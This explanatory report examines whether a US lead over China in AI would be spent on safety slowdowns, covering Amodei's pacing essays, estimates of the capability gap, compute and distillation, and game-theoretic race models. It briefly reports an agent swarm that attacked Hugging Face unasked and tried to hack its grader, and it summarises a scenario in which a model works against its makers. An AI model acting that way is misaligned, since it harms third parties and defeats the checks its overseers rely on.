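# Would the US government and AI companies use a lead over China to slow down for safety?

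## The argument that a lead buys time for caution

Many people who want the United States to keep its best computer chips out of China defend the policy on safety grounds. They argue that if American companies are well ahead of Chinese ones in artificial intelligence, they can slow down when a new system looks dangerous, but if the two sides are level, neither can. The argument combines two policies that might otherwise conflict, holding China back and holding American companies back. It also depends on the prediction that the US government and the companies, once comfortably ahead, would give up some of their lead to be careful.

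Frontier companies develop models that are at or near the most capable in the world. The American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance. All of them need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run their models, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best chips for this. Since 2022, US chip export controls have restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and machines the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

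People who want AI development slowed mostly fear that developers will lose control of their systems, or that criminals and terrorists will use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Finding and fixing such dangers takes time, and new models arrive quickly. A safety slowdown is a deliberate delay because of such dangers. "Pacing", a term that spread in 2026, means keeping frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it.

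### Amodei's case for pacing

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) addresses an old objection to slowing down, that it is unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei wrote that this was a good objection in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangerous systems to come. The models of 2026 can do these things, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them about how training goes right and wrong.

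Two developments convinced Amodei that the extra time had become necessary as well as useful. First, he wrote, progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims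 their makers intend.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, quotes two passages from Amodei. In one, Amodei says that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, or Chinese projects that are not pacing will pull ahead. In the other, he concludes that democracies should stay as far ahead as they can, because a big lead provides "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively."

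Suppose the best Chinese model is eight months behind the best American one. A six-month delay would leave the Americans two months ahead. A ten-month delay would leave them two months behind, and much of the safety gain would be lost because the most powerful system in the world would belong to a developer who never slowed down. Each month added to the lead lets the Americans delay a month longer without falling behind. This is why an essay about slowing down includes a call for tougher measures against China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the main ones as selling China no advanced chips, cracking down on chip smuggling, and preventing unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei expects such measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, according to a passage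 quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

The argument is logically strong. It doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, and it gives people who fear China and people who fear AI a reason to support the same chip rules. But the lead may be too short. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* put the best American systems at least several months ahead and suggested that tighter controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Slowing down for an extra year or two would probably use up more than the present lead, and roughly all of the hoped-for one, unless China slowed down too. The wider lead would also take several years to build, while the swarm Amodei fears is less than a year or so away, so anyone who slowed down in 2026 or 2027 would be using up the lead that already existed.

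Each month of delay may use up less than a month of the lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

### Earlier versions

People who made this argument did not always call for a bigger lead. In 2023, not long after OpenAI released GPT-4, the newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued that the United States was already far enough ahead to set up guardrails, even if they stifled some innovation. It rejected the idea that the country had to choose between regulating and competing.

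Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that a lead of a year or two would give the United States some margin for getting safety right, while a lead of a month or two would give it none. He expected the most dangerous stretch of progress to be very fast and wanted the country to have time to spare when it came. Amodei drew the same lesson in early 2025, after DeepSeek released models that came close to the American frontier. In a line that ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview, he wrote that the releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago."

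"AI 2027" (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how a company might use a lead to slow down. A fictional American company a few months ahead of its Chinese rival finds signs that its best model is working against it. In the slowdown ending, a committee of officials and executives votes to shut that model down and return to an older one whose reasoning people can follow, while the government gives the company most of the other American companies' compute so that China does not overtake it. In the other ending, the company has the same lead, but the committee votes to carry on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

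Anthropic's paper on 2028 also uses the phrase "breathing room", but in a slightly different way. The company warns that a neck-and-neck race would push developers to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. In its favourable scenario, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use the breathing room to set rules and norms for AI. But nobody in that scenario slows down. In 2028 the lead is still growing, and American companies are still releasing models that make large jumps in capability. The company may well be right that a close race prevents caution, but it does not follow that a wide lead would produce it.

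Amodei has since moved part of the way back towards the 2023 position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also says that the American advantage is already big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

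### Five premises

Taken apart, the argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. There is a lead: the best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones.
2. Those who hold the lead feel that it is secure, meaning that they believe they could shorten it without being overtaken.
3. The US government would allow a safety slowdown, or require one.
4. The companies would carry it out.
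5. The time gained would go to safety work.

Chip export controls directly affect the first of these premises and only indirectly affect the rest. If each of the five premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. They are not really independent (for instance, a law could force companies to slow down when they would not choose to), so the figure only illustrates that the whole argument can be doubtful even when each premise is likely.

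A lead does not necessarily make a country feel secure. When Qian asked people in Washington who favoured stricter controls how large a lead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. Believing that the United States is ahead does not commit anyone to slowing down, either. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for his position in the AI industry outside Anthropic.

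The premise that the time gained would go to safety work gets the least attention. A company that holds a model back for three months might spend that time looking for hidden faults in it or training the next one, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. Amodei concedes that the time gained has to be used wisely.

### Three kinds of slowdown

"Slowing down" can mean delaying a release, delaying training or limiting AI-run research, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

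In a release delay, a company keeps a finished model from the public while development continues. This costs revenue but need not reduce the company's lead in capability. It may even protect that lead, because rivals cannot distil a model without access to it. The essay *America First* makes a similar point, which it presents as speculation, that slower public releases do not necessarily imply much slower progress inside the companies. If so, American companies could agree to release models more slowly and stay just as far ahead of China, which makes a withheld model weak evidence that anyone would give up a lead.

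A training delay means that the training of a more capable model starts late or stops partway. The next step in capability then arrives later, and a rival who keeps working gains on the leader. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as delaying the date at which AIs above a set level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction, so a release delay alone would not qualify.

Limits on AI-run research restrict how much of the work of building their successors AI systems may do. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace such research through international coordination, as IFP recounts. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is cautious about their case, saying that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up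 capabilities or how severe the risks would be. Amodei's follow-up essay also proposes speed limits here. If he is right about what has driven progress since the summer, these limits would slow progress more than the other two measures. Qian also notes that some people propose using recursive self-improvement to widen the gap with China. If the US did this, it would be building its lead with the same research that the lead was supposed to help it restrain.

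### Other things a lead can buy

Safety competes with other reasons to give up part of a lead, and the clearest example so far is money. In December 2025 the Trump administration dropped its presumption against licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. Under the terms described in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), officials review each application, sales to China may not exceed half of the volume sold in the United States, and the Treasury takes a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's chief executive has put the Chinese market at perhaps $50 billion a year. The policy has probably shortened the US lead only slightly, since Beijing has discouraged purchases, but the administration was willing to take the risk. Opponents of the controls would deny that such sales shorten the lead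 at all. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American chipmakers ahead, and that restrictions push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

Anthropic's paper names other uses for a lead: stronger cyber defences, deterrence of Chinese aggression, a larger share of the world market, and leverage over Beijing in talks on trade and AI. Several of these require the Americans to keep or extend the lead for as long as they want the benefit. A president who relies on an AI advantage to deter a war has a reason not to let it shrink to allow more testing. And a company can always use its head start to build an even more capable model, which requires no decision to change course.

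### What would count as evidence

A slowdown supports the argument if a company or government chose it, gave up something significant for it, and could do so because it was ahead. For example, a company that stops training because its data centre is late didn't choose to slow down, and one that withholds a model it could hardly have sold gives up very little.

The hardest part of the argument to establish is that the lead causes the slowdown. Companies may slow down after an accident because it frightened them, and they might have done the same if they were behind. Better evidence would be a decision-maker saying they could delay because they were ahead, or a pattern in which leaders took more care than followers and became less careful as rivals got closer. Long periods in which someone was clearly ahead and did not slow down are evidence against the argument, at least where there was a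 known danger.

Amodei makes one roughly relevant claim in the November essay, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. As Anthropic's chief executive, he is not a neutral source. The lead he means is also a commercial one, over OpenAI and Google as much as over anyone in China, and a company can fall behind its American rivals without the US lead over China shrinking.

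## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would cost

In late 2026 the best Chinese models performed about as well as the best American models had six to seven months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01, calls this delay the backward-looking gap. It calls the time Chinese companies would need to reach the current American level the forward-looking gap, which may be different. Anyone deciding whether to slow down needs to know the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires a forecast of China's chips, talent and research speed, so published figures are usually backward-looking.

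### Measuring the gap

The most thorough estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute whose Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into a single score. One way to convert scores into months is to find when an American model first matched a given Chinese one. DeepSeek V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 31 March, had the same score, so DeepSeek was eight months behind. The other way is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which the top score rises, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released ten days after DeepSeek's model, scored 152.0, a lead of 7.4 points or a little over six months.

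Neither figure is precise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for DeepSeek V3.2 runs from about 141 to 147, and six points is about five months of progress. The gap also jumps whenever either side releases a model. Since 2023 it has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now Chinese. For open-weight models, Epoch reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the choice of method can change the estimated lag by about three months.

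The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in a technical report that Lawfare quotes. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for V4 Pro and for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

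The evaluators also disagree about the trend. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, while the British institute thinks it has shrunk from six to ten months in 2025. An independent index from Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and DeepSeek has an interest in looking competitive. But all the estimates for this model fall between three and eight months.

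Later models are in the same range. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, but Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint US-UK assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Epoch placed GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap might reach nine months. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and an opponent of slowing down, put the lead at six to nine months in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), as did Dan Wang, a writer on China, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

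By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap "has closed almost completely". According to Futurism, this is based on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and where the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Arena's votes are weak evidence about the capabilities that make people want a slowdown, because voters can easily like an answer from a model that would fail at harder work. Kimi K3, for example, topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch but was half a year behind in the government cyber tests.

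Public release dates probably understate the lead. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author personally estimates that this adds about two months, which would make the true lead about nine months. All of these figures describe the best American company, and the others have smaller leads.

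### From chips to months

ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, of how much of China's position depends on American models.

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
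3. Chinese companies recover part of this through distillation. IFP calibrated its estimate on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation, and arrived at about 6.5 months.
4. This leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch measures.

The experiments show why distillation might matter. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But matching a frontier model takes far more data, and a small model's gain can't be converted directly into months of progress at the frontier.

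The second step depends on diminishing returns to compute. Each further step in capability requires a multiple of the compute that the last one did, so what matters is how many times the leader's compute is double the follower's. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is about three and a quarter:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. By the same rule, this would cut the ratio from 16 to 4, or from four doublings to two, and so halve the lead.

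Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute range from about 5 to 1 to roughly 10 to 1. The highest is from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio at 9 to 1, and Wang puts it at 7 to 1. The lowest is from an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, in which the United States has 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 per cent.

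Much of the disagreement comes from what people count. Parrack compares the two countries, and national totals include chips that run other companies' services or do no frontier research. IFP, as ChinaTalk describes it, compares the top AI companies, and a country can have plenty of chips while its best AI developers have few. 80,000 Hours blurs this distinction by giving 16 to 1 as the national ratio. The result can also depend on how an estimate counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and on when it was made, since both sides are buying chips quickly.

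Parrack also estimates that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 16 among the top companies, unless that Chinese company has far more chips than its domestic rivals.

The ratio also affects the distillation estimate. The next table applies the rule above to several ratios and subtracts the measured lead of seven months from each result. The last column shows the difference, which distillation and other factors would have to explain.

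| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 7 | 9.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 9 | 10.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 6 months |

Distillation has to be very important to explain why China is so close if the compute ratio is 16 to 1, but it hardly has to matter if the ratio is 5 to 1. Its estimated contribution also shrinks if the true lead is nine months because companies keep some models private. Compute alone would then predict a 13-month lead, leaving only four months for distillation to explain. The ChinaTalk article nevertheless suggests that China probably gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American advances. IFP's figure is a reasonable central guess, but the close match between its result and Epoch's measurement makes it look more certain than it is.

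### Why a month of delay can cost less than a month

If Chinese AI progress depends partly on American progress, slowing frontier AI development in the US would also slow China. This is the follower effect. ChinaTalk compares it to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, who blocks the wind.

One way Chinese companies keep up is distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, notes that this generates training data on American computers and so frees Chinese companies' scarce chips for other work. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Chinese companies can also adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, read about promising techniques, or steal secrets. They can buy specialised datasets and training environments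 for much less money a few months after American companies did. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese equivalents of a new American model appear after roughly four to six months.

A follower that depends on copying will find it hard to take the lead. Anson Ho of Epoch AI lists three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: improve algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. He banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, and according to AI Under Heaven, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could close the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass Claude.

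Catching up with a leader that has stopped is much easier than overtaking it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match a given model after about eight to twelve months. A long American pause would therefore use up most of the lead, even if it made overtaking difficult. Delaying training also wouldn't slow Chinese companies immediately, because they could keep learning from the American models already on the market until the next one was due.

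Because compute has diminishing returns, American companies could cut their compute by a larger proportion than their lead would shrink. If they halved the compute they use to develop new models, the lead that compute alone supports would fall by about a quarter under the rule above, from 13 months to just under ten. The other half of that compute would be free for safety work or for serving customers. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

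Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the speed of research. Parrack compares two leading companies, one with 3.5 times the compute of the other, and assumes that their AI systems are equally capable and that AI does a growing share of the research. The company with more compute can then run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that its research would go only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

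This is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed generally rises with the square root of compute, an American company with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute could match the rival's speed with about 29 per cent of its own. It could instead use twice as much compute as the rival for research, move about 1.4 times as fast, and have over 40 per cent of its compute left for safety and security.

The calculation assumes equal capability, so it mostly describes what would happen after the lead had gone. An American company that was still ahead would have better AI researchers as well as more of them. But faster research gives little advantage if the rival can copy the results, and Parrack accepts that the American lead is unreliable until the companies protect themselves better against spies. Parrack also argues that some delays may not slow a company down overall. OpenAI has lost weeks to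 months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these.

### Three delays worked through

How much of its lead the US would lose by delaying depends on how much the delay would also slow Chinese companies, which no one has measured. IFP's estimate that distillation closes half the gap is for a different quantity. The table below starts with a seven-month American lead and compares a case in which a US delay doesn't slow Chinese companies with one in which it slows them by half as long. The half is only an illustration.

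| Delay | Lead left without the follower effect | Lead left if half the delay passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 90-day wait before the next training run | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| Six-month release delay: lead among public models | 1 month | 4 months |
| Six-month release delay: lead inside the companies | 7 months | 10 months |

A six-week delay to the main training run would shorten the American lead by at most about a fifth, and probably by less, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and data in the meantime.

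A 90-day waiting period that covers only releases need not shrink the American lead in capability at all. If a company has to wait before starting its next training run, each wait could shorten the lead by up to three months. Under a permanent rule, with two new models a year, the waits would total six months a year. They would use up a seven-month lead in 14 months if they didn't slow Chinese developers too, or in 28 months if half of each delay passed on to those developers.

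The six-month release delay is the longest of the three but would set back American capabilities the least. China would appear to be catching up because the public American models would be older, but the models inside American companies would keep improving. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have less to distil.

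With a seven-month lead, the Americans could take any one of these delays and still be ahead, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants would probably use up the lead.

### What could make a delay more expensive

All of this assumes that China doesn't gain chips much faster than the United States during the slowdown. 80,000 Hours expects that by the end of 2027 about two thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips, which Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle or, most often, rent in other countries. In 2026 they also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just below the limits in the export rules. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If gaps in the export controls like these doubled China's compute relative to America's, the lead would shrink by about three and a quarter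 months, in addition to any time lost to a slowdown.

Better enforcement of export controls would widen the American lead. After Malaysia started requiring permits for exports of AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. If China had only its own chips and couldn't distil American models, that ratio would imply a lead of about 18 months. This is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic considers possible, but a 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 170 to 1. Anthropic presumably expects AI-assisted research to make up the difference.

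China could also pool its compute. Both countries currently divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses, as the AI Futures Project notes in explaining why a five-to-one American advantage should give a lead of only three to six months. A government that pooled its country's chips could quickly change the comparison. If a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of one Chinese rival, four such rivals together would have slightly more than the American company. The United States has more chips to pool, but its companies are fierce competitors. The first objection Parrack lists to the case for pacing is that China might pool its compute when America cannot.

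If AI speeds up research, a short delay could put an American company far behind. Suppose AI systems above a certain level make research three times as fast, and an American company reaches that level seven months before a Chinese one. If the American company pauses there for six months, the Chinese company is still a month away from that level, and the American one can restart and pull away. If it pauses for ten months, only four months longer, the Chinese company gets three months of faster research and is ahead by nine months of progress at the old speed.

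How seriously to take this depends on whether automation has such a sudden effect. Amodei dates a sharp speed-up to the summer of 2026. Epoch's index had risen in a roughly straight line for the two years before that, but it tracks public models, so it would show a sudden change late.

China may also need American models less than the follower effect requires. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models are a good way to start training a model to reason but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress, so losing access to them would not slow Chinese companies much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese developers had used Claude for and judged the impact very mixed. But Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates in Hindustan Times that the gap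 could almost double without distillation, which agrees with IFP.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that if Chinese models always arrive a few months after American ones, copying is a better explanation than independent innovation. But a steady ratio of Chinese to American compute would also produce a steady lag, so the lag alone can't establish which explanation is right.

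Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation, which might show how much distillation has narrowed the American lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99 per cent. If that fall lasts and IFP is right, the lead should grow towards 13 months. If the lead stays near seven months despite the fall, distillation mattered less than IFP thought. The result may not be clear-cut, because Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and distillers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes code, even when its reasoning is hidden.

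If Chinese companies could no longer distill American models, they would fall further behind, but their progress would not slow when the Americans slowed down. With a 13-month lead and no follower effect, a three-month training delay would leave the Americans ten months ahead. That is still more than the 5.5 months left by the same delay in the illustration above, but each month of delay would shorten the lead by a full month.

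## What models of technology races say about a leader's caution

Even if the United States has time to slow down, it may not choose to. Economists and philosophers have studied this choice with simple mathematical models of technology races. The models help clarify what has to be true for a lead to produce caution, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

### The leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*

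*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later papers still build on. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, but care slows it down, and the fastest team wins.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
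- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. The team with the highest *c − s* wins.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
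- *Δ* is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader can work out how careful it can be before the follower would try to overtake.

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower is less capable by *Δ*, so it can win only with a safety level below *s − Δ*.
2. If it wins that way, its expected payoff is at most *s − Δ*, the chance that its AI works.
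3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*.
4. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s − Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ/e*.
5. Up to that limit the leader wins anyway, and more safety improves its own chance of a good outcome. So it goes to the limit:

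*s* = *Δ/e*, or 1 if *Δ* is larger than *e*

If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it tried 0.3, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The follower's expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, compared with 0.15 if it let the leader win. At the same enmity, the leader chooses 0.8 when the gap is 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, and it can be completely safe when the gap is 0.5 or more.

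Of the models' results, this one most strongly supports the idea that a lead makes a developer more cautious. A longer lead always means more safety, and the leader gives up as much of its lead for safety as the follower's incentives allow. When *e* is 1, the leader slows down until a follower taking no precautions would catch up.

To convert the gap roughly into months, suppose complete safety would take 18 months, the middle of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A seven-month lead is then a gap of 7/18. At maximum enmity, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.39 with that lead and 0.72 with a 13-month lead. If each month of delay also slowed the follower by half a month, the seven-month lead would be enough for a safety level of 0.78.

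The enmity in the formula is the follower's, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. Halving that enmity gives the leader as much room for caution as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. If a policy lengthened the American lead by 10 per cent but made China 20 per cent more hostile to an American victory, the United States would have less room for caution than before.

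### Information, rivals and enmity

The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 1 and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

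Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed.

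Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race in their model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At high enmity, publishing every team's capabilities is at least as dangerous as letting each team know only its own, but at low enmity it can be safer.

Those results are averages, and a leader that knows it has a large lead is still more careful than one that doesn't know the gap. Two teams with an enmity of 1 that don't know the gap between them would each choose a safety level of 0.5. A leader who learned that the gap was 0.7 would raise its level to 0.7, while one who learned that it was 0.1 would cut its level to 0.1. Knowing the gap increases the danger on average because small gaps are more common than large ones in the model.

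### A leader who pauses while the follower sprints

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, applies similar ideas to two countries. Each country either pauses or races towards superintelligence. If a country that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a country that pauses wins, there is none. Unlike in the earlier model, a catastrophe can do more harm than a safe win does good. Four parameters determine what the countries do:

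- the capability gap, *Δ*
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measured against the benefit of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the result depend less on the gap.

There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the leader does | What the follower does |
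|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the follower to pause | Pauses if it expects the leader to pause |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Subversion is the most relevant to the argument for a lead, because the leader slows down without any agreement. According to the paper's appendix, a leader will pause against a racing follower if

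*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × [exp((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1] × *P* − 1

where *s* is 0.85, the safety level of a country that races, and *P* is the leader's chance of losing if both sides race.

Suppose the winner takes everything, *σ* is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2. If both countries race, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning. If it pauses alone, that chance falls to 62 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent. The leader therefore pauses if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.35 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Pausing alone would be much harder to justify if the two countries were level, because the threshold would then be 8.9.

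But the lead also makes the follower less willing to pause. When the countries are level, each will join a pause if *C* is at least 1.6. With the gap of 0.2, the follower joins only if *C* is at least 3.6. A country that is far behind will probably lose if both sides are careful, so it gives up little by taking the risk of sprinting. At this gap, for any *C* between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower sprints.

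The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. In the preprint, a country that "pauses" can still win the race and faces no risk of catastrophe if it wins, which is closer to careful development than to stopping. This makes pausing look more attractive than it would be for a country that had to stop.

### Followers who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), looks more closely at the follower. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, such as a new AI weapon. In each round, a state can wait or deploy a version of what it has. A more capable version gives its owner a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster in which both states suffer. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

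A follower gambles on its inferior technology if losing would be very bad for it and the technology has a decent chance of working. If it caught up, it would be more careful because it could get the same performance with less risk. A race with a clear leader is therefore more dangerous than a close one in this case. The leader may also take more risks, hoping to win before the follower causes a disaster. If losing would be only moderately bad for the follower, or its technology is poor, it waits, and a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one.

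Risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that cutting corners wouldn't help it. A lead can therefore be dangerous if it is long enough to make the follower desperate but too short to make it give up. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such dangerous range, because the leader knows exactly what the follower would need to do to win and can prevent it. No one knows whether the present American lead is in that range, but there is reason to worry that it is, because the best Chinese models are capable enough that a gamble on cutting corners could plausibly work.

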